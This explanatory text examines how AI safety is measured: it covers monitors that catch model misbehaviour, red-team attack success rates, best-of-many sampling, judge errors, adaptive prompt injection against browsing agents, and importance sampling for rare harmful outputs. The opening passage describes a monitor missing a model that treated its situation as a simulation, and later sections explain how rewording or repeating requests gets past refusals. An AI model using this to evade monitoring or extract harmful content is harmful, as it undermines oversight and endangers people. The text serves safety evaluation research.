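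The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring but weak evidence that it would catch others. Even if the four were a random sample of all such incidents, a search with 50% sensitivity would catch all of them about one time in 16. Anthropic also already knew about these incidents when it designed the search.

Anthropic tested several automatic monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new system for blocking dangerous actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. Another type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, caught two of the incidents but missed the one that worried Anthropic most. In that incident, the model had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. Counting only the incidents that monitor caught would have made the problem look less serious than it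 was.

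## What a red-team success rate measures

Missed cases and false alarms distort counts of harm in conversations that would have taken place whether or not anyone was measuring harm. In red-teaming, the testers also decide what to ask a model, how many times to ask it and what counts as a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that these decisions define what a success rate estimates.

### Goals, criterion and combining rule

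An attack success rate counts goals (the harmful things that a tester wants from the model), not attempts, and the tester may make hundreds of attempts at each goal. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the rate as an estimate of a probability that depends on:

- a distribution of goals, which the test prompts are supposed to represent
- a criterion of success, which the judge tries to apply
- a rule for combining all the attempts at a goal into one verdict.

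The prompts, the success criterion and the rule for combining attempts need not match ordinary use. One set of prompts has ten for each of 16 categories of harm, so every category counts equally, but in GPT-5.4's production traffic, violations involving sexual content were 30 times as common as those involving self-harm. The criterion may count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if the answer is useless. The combining rule may credit the tester with the best of several hundred attempts, while most users would give up after a few.

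The choice of goals also affects comparisons between categories. Chouldechova and colleagues liken some of these to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. If a model fails more often on prompts about adult content than on prompts about hate, the adult-content prompts may have been easier to fail. The comparison would be meaningful if both sets came from real users' harmful requests, because the rates would then measure how often the model complies with each kind in practice.

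*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks (standard tests researchers use to compare models). It shows that two systems with similar failure rates can differ tenfold in risk once the calculation includes how common the requests are.

### The best of many attempts

If each attempt at a goal has a probability p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

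1 − (1 − p)^K

If a prompt succeeds 1% of the time, the probability of at least one success in 392 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 0.98. A goal that is rarely achieved in a single attempt is therefore very likely to be counted as a success.

A published comparison of two attack methods on Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023, reported a success rate of 0.89 for the new method and 0.31 for the established one. But for each goal, the new method generated 392 answers, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring program picked the most promising one for the judge. The established method generated only one answer. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that sets two-year survival on a new treatment against three-year survival on the old one. The new method may be better, but a fair test would also have picked the established method's best answer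 from 392.

To find out how much the settings had contributed, Chouldechova and colleagues generated 49 answers to each of 100 prompts under every setting. The single-try rate stayed at about 0.2 under nearly all settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings made the model's answers more varied.

Two hypothetical models show how the second rate can rise while the first stays the same. Model A always fails on 20 of 100 goals and never on the other 80. Model B has a 20% chance of failing on each goal.

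| What counts as success on a goal | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| A single try succeeds | 20% | 20% |
| At least one of 10 tries succeeds | 20% | 89% |
| At least one of 50 tries succeeds | 20% | Over 99.9% |
| All of 10 tries succeed | 20% | Under 0.1% |

More varied answers make a model more like Model B. It becomes safer on some goals, but it gains a small chance of failing on others where it never failed before, and repeated attempts make those failures more likely to appear.

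Repeating an unaltered prompt can work almost as well as a sophisticated attack. Another study had tested 17 attack methods, with about 50 attempts per goal, against a baseline of 160 harmful prompts sent once each, unaltered. On a small version of Llama 2, the baseline success rate was 0.31, the best method's was 0.88, and most of the others' were below 0.6. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same unaltered prompts to that model 50 times each, the rate reached 0.83. The two studies used different judges, so their figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that much of the apparent power of these methods came from the number of attempts.

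Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly marks 1% of its answers as harmful. If those errors are independent, the model will appear to fail on 39% of goals after 50 attempts per goal and on 98% after 392. This is a severe form of Eddington bias, because one error among hundreds of correct verdicts is enough to move a goal over the threshold.

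A stricter rule for combining verdicts lowers the success rate. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found in *The Great Pretender* that requiring a harmful verdict in all ten evaluations, instead of just one, lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points.

### Prompts that ask for nothing forbidden

Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 prompts in the repetition experiment and found that many were harmless, although their creators meant each one to violate the usage policies of major AI companies. One prompt in the adult content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Even the safest models complied with many of the prompts at the first attempt, and in some categories, such as adult content, the single-try success rate was as high as 0.8 to 0.94.

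They also checked the ten prompts on political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with only one of the prompts would clearly have violated the policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Many asked whether the model could do something forbidden, such as writing campaign material for particular groups, without giving the details the model would need. A model that answered "yes" and asked for more information had not yet produced anything harmful.

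The original study reported success rates above 0.80 for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban. If only the one clear violation counts, at most one in ten goals could have produced a harmful answer. If the borderline ones also count, the maximum rises to eight in ten, so the result depends mostly on how one reads the policy.

The figure of 0.83 for plain repetition has the same weakness. It is a fair baseline for attack methods tested on the same prompts, but it doesn't show that repetition extracts harmful material for 83% of truly harmful goals.

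### Judges that make different mistakes

Suppose that two models both have a true success rate of 0.5, and that a judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. Chouldechova and colleagues show that one model can still score 0.46 and the other 0.60. The relation between flag rate, sensitivity and specificity explains the gap:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers that the judge catches | 76% | 90% |
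| Harmless answers that it wrongly counts as harmful | 16% | 30% |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured success rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Researchers need the judge's error rates for each model, because its overall accuracy would not show whether they differ. Chouldechova and colleagues say that few studies of attacks check these rates. They cite one study in which changing the judge changed which model appeared more vulnerable. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language-model judge gave 64% and 36%.

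Judges also disagree about what harm is. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm. Most of the others took one from earlier work or left it to the judging software. They then applied eight widely used judges to the same 1,040 answers, half from Llama 2 and half from its successor Llama 3. The success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. A human reviewer put them at 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

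Two of the eight judges disagreed about which model was safer. One gave success rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, mostly because it did not flag fake news and fake reviews that the reviewer had counted as harmful. The other gave 3.5% and 7.7%, because it flagged many of Llama 3's refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The first judge's error is partly a disagreement about whether misinformation counts as harmful, but flagging refusals is plainly a mistake.

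The success rate also depends on which grades count as a success. When one judge graded answers from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if grades of 3 and above counted and 1.3% if only the highest grade did.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the effect of the scoring method from that of the prompts. They collected answers from 13 open models to every prompt in five benchmarks, then scored each answer with all five benchmarks' scoring methods. On one benchmark's prompts, its own method rated 97% of the answers unsafe, while the other four rated 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same answers unsafe. For eight of the 13 models, changing the scoring method altered the unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, a result the researchers call suggestive.

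These disagreements obscure small differences more than large ones. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment, the safest model stayed among the three safest whichever prompts and scoring method they used, but one model adapted for finance moved across nine places in the ranking. When Wan and colleagues tested a second, much stronger kind of attack, all eight judges ranked it far above the first. A success rate can therefore distinguish a very vulnerable model from a very robust one, even when its exact value means little.

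Most success rates also count every failure equally. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 166 rely mainly or entirely on the share of answers that pass or fail, and only 36 distinguish levels of severity. Pass-or-fail scores don't measure average severity, which a strict counterpart of Malmquist bias would distort.

### Proof that a failure exists

Red-teaming can be useful without measuring a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt it from their criticism when it serves as an "existence proof" by finding examples of bad behaviour, including unanticipated kinds. Like OpenAI's stress tests, red-teaming can also find severe harms that are too rare to appear in a sample of ordinary traffic.

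Failing to find an example of harmful behaviour is usually weaker evidence than finding one. Kaur considers a model that gives no harmful answers to 520 harmful prompts, the size of a widely used set called AdvBench. The true failure rate on such prompts is then below 0.57%, with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't apply to ordinary use unless the prompts represent it. Even if they did, the bound would allow up to 570 harmful answers per 100,000, about five times the rate of GPT-5.4's most common type of disallowed content in production.

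A clean result is weaker evidence when the harm is rare. Finding no failures in 520 prompts shifts the odds by a factor of 14 towards a failure rate of 0.5% rather than 1%. It shifts them by a factor of only 1.3 towards 0.05% rather than 0.1%, because a clean result was likely at either of those rates.

Kaur's calculation treats the prompts as independent, but many AdvBench prompts are close copies of one another. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, kept only 207 of the 520 after removing near-duplicates. If each copy always gave the same result as its original, a test with no failures would show only that the failure rate was below 1.4%.

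A skilled red team can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a team's campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails against a model, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. Kaur estimates that a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about whether a harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%.

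But if the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure improves the odds that a model is acceptable by a factor of only 1.5. The team therefore has to know how often its methods break models that are safe enough to release, as well as how often they break unsafe ones. Kaur considers the first rate harder to estimate.

### The risk from a determined attacker

Counting the best of many attempts exaggerates the risk from a user who asks once, but it may be the right measure for an attacker who can keep trying. Someone who wants dangerous instructions may need only one good answer. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that single-try tests understate this risk because attackers can automate thousands of attempts.

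Testing every goal thousands of times is expensive, so Feng and colleagues developed a way to forecast the result from a smaller test. They assume that each goal has its own fixed chance of success per attempt, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of goals that have not yet succeeded then falls roughly as a power of the number of attempts. If R_n is the success rate after n attempts, the forecast for a larger number N is

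R_N ≈ 1 − (1 − R_n) × (n / N)^a

The exponent a depends on how many goals have a chance of success close to zero. The more there are, the smaller a is and the more slowly the success rate rises. Suppose 70% of goals have succeeded after 100 attempts and a is 0.3. After 1,000 attempts, the remaining 30% should shrink by a factor of 10^0.3, or about 2, to about 15%, which gives a success rate of about 85%.

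In tests, forecasts of the success rate after 1,000 attempts, based on data from 100 attempts, were wrong by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. One attack method started with a lower success rate than another but overtook it by the 15th attempt, so anyone comparing them on a single attempt would have misjudged which was the greater threat from a persistent attacker.

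The forecast assumes a beta distribution, under which every goal succeeds eventually, so it will overestimate the long-run risk if some goals are impossible. It also treats the attack, the model and the judge as one process, so the judge's false alarms accumulate along with the real successes. An attacker also has to recognize the one good answer among hundreds of bad ones. In the experiments by Chouldechova and colleagues, letting a separate scoring program choose the answer lowered the success rate only modestly, but that program had the same kind of training as the judge, and a real attacker may find the choice much harder.

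Attackers can also learn from their failures. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven AI agents that browse the web against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page to make an agent act against its user's wishes. Fixed attacks succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of 1,024 tasks. When the attacker could make up to 64 attempts and revise the attack in response to the agent, success rates ranged from 31% to 95%.

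Part of that increase comes from counting the best of 64 attempts. The formula for repeated attempts gives the highest success rate that repetition alone could produce, which would occur only if every task were equally vulnerable. The table compares this maximum with the results for four of the agents.

| Model behind the agent | Fixed attack | Ceiling for 64 repetitions | Up to 64 revised attempts |
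|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 79% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95% |

Repetition alone could explain the whole increase for Sonnet 5, but not for the last three models, so revising the attack must have helped against those three. The fixed attacks also gave a poor ranking. Sonnet 5 did worse against them than the other three models in the table, but it was the most resistant of all seven to an adaptive attacker.

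### Wording that triggers a refusal

Standard test prompts can also understate risk because they are too blunt. Golchin and Wetter found that AdvBench and another popular set, HarmBench, are full of incriminating phrases such as "without getting caught". They argue that real attackers rarely write like this, and that models learn to refuse requests because of these phrases more than because of the harm involved.

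To test this, they had a language model rewrite the requests without such wording while keeping the harmful purpose. Across ten models, the average success rate rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench and from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench. The criterion was stricter for the rewritten requests, since an answer had to be both unsafe and usable in practice, while for the originals it only had to be unsafe.

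The requests in these sets are the easiest for a model's safeguards to detect, much as the stars in a flux-limited sample are the easiest to see. A low failure rate on them is therefore weak evidence of how the model handles requests that are harder to detect. This selection effect runs in the opposite direction from the one that critics of red-teaming usually have in mind.

The size of the increase is harder to interpret. The rewriting also changed the setting of some requests, and Golchin and Wetter use a version of the same procedure as an attack method. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of removing incriminating words from the effect of disguising the request skilfully. In addition, the same language model both rewrote the requests and judged the answers.

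The 87.5% figure is no better than 3.9% as an estimate of harm in ordinary use. Some people with bad intentions may well ask bluntly, so the original prompts could be a fair test of how a model responds to them. The rewritten prompts are closer to what a careful attacker might send. To combine the two into a single rate, researchers would need to know how real attackers phrase their requests, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks.

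## Estimating rare harmful outputs by sampling from a less safe model

Even a heavily biased sample can give an unbiased rate if the investigator knows exactly how it is skewed. Nobody can measure this exactly for red-teamers' samples, but an investigator can calculate it for a language model's outputs, because the model assigns a probability to every answer it could write. The investigator can collect answers from an altered version of the model that misbehaves often, then calculate how likely the original model was to give each one.

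### Weighting answers by their probabilities

Statisticians call this importance sampling. Let p be the probability that the real model gives a particular answer to a query, and q the probability that the altered model gives it. Each harmful answer from the altered model counts as p / q, its weight, and each harmless answer counts as zero:

estimated chance of a harmful answer = sum of the harmful answers' weights ÷ number of answers drawn

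Suppose the investigator draws 1,000 answers from the altered model, and 200 of them are harmful, with an average weight of 0.0005 among those 200. The weights of the harmful answers add up to 200 × 0.0005 = 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0001. The real model's estimated chance of answering this query harmfully is 1 in 10,000. The raw share of harmful answers, 20%, was 2,000 times too high. This method is inverse-probability weighting with weights that the investigator can calculate instead of estimate.

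A sample of 1,000 answers from the real model would have had a 90% chance of containing no harmful ones. If the 200 weights were about equal, the weighted estimate would be uncertain by about 6% of its value. Direct sampling would need about 2.5 million answers to be as precise.

### Ten thousand answers to the same query

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 313 harmful queries from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. The queries ask for something harmful directly, without a jailbreak. For comparison with their estimates, they first had five small open models answer each query 10,000 times. A language-model judge scored the answers from 0 to 1, and answers scoring at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

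The table gives the share of queries that produced a harmful answer. In the first column, the model answered each query once, always choosing the most likely next word. In the second, it answered each query 10,000 times with the usual randomness.

| Model | One answer | At least one of 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
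| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of queries rose from about 5 to about 232. The 74.0% is a best-of-many figure, like a red team's success rate after hundreds of attempts. It does not mean that the model usually complies, because many of those queries may have produced one harmful answer and 9,999 refusals.

With so many answers, the judge's mistakes also matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would raise at least one false alarm on 63% of queries. Olmo's result suggests that this judge is more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers. If false alarms were spread evenly over the queries, a rate of one in 50,000 would account for all of Olmo's 17.9%, so the true rate can't be much higher. But the judge may be less accurate on Llama's answers, so some of the 74.0% could still be false alarms.

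### How well the weighted estimates agreed

Angell and colleagues made the less safe version of each model by shifting its internal activity while it generated text, without retraining it. A stronger shift produces more harmful answers but also makes the altered model less like the real one, so the weights vary more. They used a tenth of the queries to find a good compromise automatically, then kept that setting for the rest.

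Estimates from 1,000 answers per query by the altered model generally agreed with those from 10,000 answers by the real one. Across all their tests, Angell and colleagues estimated that the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. They also tried it on leading but innocent questions that might elicit flattery or invented facts. It was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, with the largest advantage for the rarest misbehaviour.

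The agreement is weak evidence about the rarest outputs, because 10,000 answers are too few to measure them. The comparison also left out queries for which direct sampling had found no harmful answer, which introduced Eddington bias into the direct estimates. A query with a true risk of one in 100,000 had about a 10% chance of being included, and if it was, its direct estimate was at least ten times too high. Some of the published estimates are far smaller, such as 5 in a trillion for one query to Phi-4, and nobody has checked those against anything.

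A later test was less favourable. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, ran the method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 answers per estimate and averaged five runs. The estimates differed from the results of 10,000 direct samples by 31% for disinformation, 44% for hate and harassment, and 129% for illegal goods. Five runs of direct sampling would typically have been off by about 10% in the first two categories and by a third for illegal goods.

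A possible reason is that the altered model in that test was no less safe than the original, so sampling from it had no advantage. For disinformation, the altered model gave harmful answers 2.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the original. For hate and harassment, the rates were 1.9% and 3.8%. Liu and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method and may not have found the best settings for it. Still, the result shows that the method's efficiency depends on finding a suitable altered model, which may take some skill.

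### Overlap between the two models

The altered model must be able to give every harmful answer that the real model might give, and it must not make any of the likelier ones too rare. Small differences compound quickly because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). If the altered model makes each of 100 tokens 10% less likely than the real model does, the whole answer has a weight of about 38,000.

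In the earlier example, the 200 harmful answers had an average weight of 0.0005. Suppose that 199 of them had weights of about 0.00025 and the last had a weight of 0.05. That one answer would supply half of the estimate. If answers like it turn up about once in 1,000 draws, more than a third of samples of 1,000 draws will contain none, and the estimate will come out at 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. The remaining weights would be nearly equal, so the investigator would have no sign that anything was missing.

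Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that an altered model can produce plenty of harmful answers by repeating a few kinds, while producing too few of the kinds that the real model is most likely to give. They add that similar weights across a sample do not guarantee that the sample covers everything important.

Testing estimates of much rarer events required events whose true probability could be found without direct sampling, which would take about 100 billion answers to measure the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to within 10%. The tests therefore used harmless events, mostly the appearance of a particular token somewhere in the output. The model computes the probability of that token at every step, even when it outputs a different one, so a modest number of ordinary outputs gives an accurate reference value.

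The method trains the altered model to produce the event more often but penalizes it for differing from the original. For token events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the training. With 128 outputs per estimate on GPT-2, a small older model, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million typically fell within a factor of 16 of the truth, which is accurate enough to distinguish one in 10 million from one in 10 billion. It is unclear whether the method would work as well for harmful answers, because harm can take many more forms than a single token and there is no independent reference value to check the estimates against.

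An altered model can also become unsuitable when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues estimated how often a tiny story-writing model produced toxic stories, then lowered the threshold for toxicity so that 6.6 times as many stories counted. Under the original definition, Angell and colleagues' method was off by 3%. Reusing the same samples for the wider definition gave an estimate that was 58% too low, because the altered model had written mainly the most toxic stories and few of the milder ones.

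Their alternative, the weighted ensemble, doesn't need a second model. The real model writes many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals. At each pause, the program copies unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards harm and drops some of the others, while keeping the total weight of each group the same. If it splits an unfinished answer with a weight of 1/1,000 into ten copies, each copy has a weight of 1/10,000. The estimate is unbiased however poorly the program predicts which answers will become harmful, although poor predictions make it less precise. Under the wider definition of toxicity, different versions of this method were off by 1% to 14%.

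### The same request in other words

An accurate estimate for one query may not hold for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries that were not meant to trick the models. The estimated risk often changed by several orders of magnitude. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to one query about spreading xenophobia was about one in 8 million for the original wording and 28% for the riskiest paraphrase.

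Picking the highest of 25 estimates tends to select one that is too high by chance. Angell and colleagues therefore took 100 queries and drew 100 new answers directly from the real models for each query's original wording and for its riskiest paraphrase. The share of queries with at least one harmful answer was higher for the paraphrase than for the original, rising from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. Most of the effect of rewording is evidently real, although the one-in-8-million figure is too small to check this way.

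### Forecasting the riskiest query

If risk varies so much between queries, a released model will eventually receive some that are riskier than anything in its tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict how risky those queries will be. It uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

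They convert each query's risk p, its chance of producing a harmful answer, into a score of −ln(−ln p), which rises as the risk rises. Among the riskiest queries, the score and the share of queries that exceed it should follow a straight line:

ln(share of queries with a higher score) = a × score + b

They fit a and b to the ten riskiest queries in a test and extend the line. In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the highest risk by the same proportion. In this invented example, it shrinks by a third each time:

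| Number of queries | Highest risk | Exponent of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | −6 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −4 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | −2.67 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | −1.78 |

A developer who had tested 1,000 queries would know the first two rows and could forecast the others. The forecast is sensitive to chance, because it depends on so few queries. If the riskiest of the 1,000 had happened to have a risk of 1 in 32,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 1 in 340.

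Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with machine-written requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. About 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, rising to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. Some misses were very large, which raised the average error on a logarithmic scale to the equivalent of a factor of 50. Underestimates, which could falsely reassure a developer, made up 34% of the forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

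They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across a whole set of queries. This chance can be high even if no single query is very risky. With 500,000 queries that each have a one-in-a-million risk, the chance is 39%.

However, most of these tests measured only the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, because sampling thousands of answers to every query would have taken too much computation. This understates the risk, since a model can convey the same information in many other sentences. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled real answers and checked them for a revealing keyword, and the average error fell to a factor of about 1.5.

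Importance sampling offers a better measure of risk for such forecasts. Angell and colleagues used it on 7,725 paraphrases, with 30% as the test set and the other 70% standing in for queries after release. They did not fit a line to the extremes. If a share F of the test queries have a risk below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is

1 − Fⁿ

For example, if 1% of test queries exceed the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new queries will. Angell and colleagues found the forecasts reliable but reported no average error to compare with that of Jones and colleagues. The task was also easier than forecasting for new users. Randomly splitting the paraphrases put versions of almost every query in both sets, so the "new" queries were mostly rewordings of test queries. If no test query exceeds the threshold, F is 1 and the forecast is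 zero for any number of new queries, whereas a fitted line can extend beyond the riskiest test query.

Both studies assume that future queries will be more numerous than the test queries but otherwise similar. Attackers who change their approach when a model refuses would break that assumption.

### From the risk of a query to prevalence

Importance sampling gives the chance of a harmful answer to a particular query. Prevalence depends on how often people send each query as well:

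prevalence = the sum, over all queries, of (the query's share of traffic × its chance of a harmful answer)

Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains a certain harmful request, and the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of complying with the usual wording. These requests then produce about one harmful answer per billion conversations. But if 1% of the people who make the request use a wording that has a 28% chance of getting a harmful answer, the rate rises to about 29 per billion. No amount of sampling from the altered model would reveal this unless the investigator knew how people phrase the request.

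A uniform sample of real conversations, like the one Williams and colleagues used for deployment simulation, would supply the missing shares, except for queries too rare to appear in it. A company could then estimate the chance of a harmful answer to each sampled query, even when that chance is too small to detect from a single answer.

Calculating the weights also requires the exact probability of each answer under both models. Angell and colleagues needed access to the models' internal workings to create the altered versions, so outside researchers can use their method on open models but not on most commercial ones. They tested only single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering. For a reasoning model, the weight would have to cover both the reasoning and the answer, and the product of thousands of ratios could vary enormously. For longer conversations, an investigator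 would also need a realistic simulation of the user.

Even with perfect weights, the method measures how often the judge would call the real model's answers harmful, so the judge's mistakes carry over into the estimate.

### Why human red-team transcripts resist reweighting

Importance sampling can in principle correct a skewed choice of queries too. Wu and Hilton (2024) did this earlier, on very small models, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They defined eight artificial sources of text, such as random Python code, and estimated how often an input from each would make a particular rare token the model's most likely next token. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and measuring them took more than 4 billion random inputs for each model and source.

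Their methods could use only about 65,000 runs of the model. The most accurate ones searched for inputs that produced the rare token and weighted each input by its probability in the original source divided by its probability in the search. But Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that for the rarest tokens the search often finds no suitable input, so the estimate is zero.

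Wu and Hilton observe that any red-teaming method could produce estimates in this way, as long as the investigator can compute the required ratios. For a prompt from a human tester, the ratio would be

the chance that an ordinary user sends this prompt ÷ the chance that the tester tries it

Wu and Hilton knew the top half because they had defined the source of the text, and the bottom half because they had designed the search. An investigator working with human testers knows neither. A tester chooses a prompt because of experience, a hunch or the model's last reply, and cannot say whether the chance of choosing it was one in 100 or one in a million. Most long prompts appear only once in any record, so counting how often testers or users have sent them does not help.

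The overlap may also be poor, because testers look for failures they can imagine, while ordinary users run into others. If the team saves only its successes, the investigator doesn't know how many attempts to divide by.

Weighting whole categories of prompts by their share of real traffic, as with topics in user ratings, is a rough substitute. It assumes that a tester's prompt is no more likely to succeed than a user's prompt in the same category, but testers try to write prompts that are more likely to succeed.

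If automated red-teaming uses a language model to write the attacks, researchers can compute each attack's probability from that model, which gives the denominator of the ratio. The numerator still requires a model of what real users send, and there may be very few examples of the most dangerous requests to build it from.
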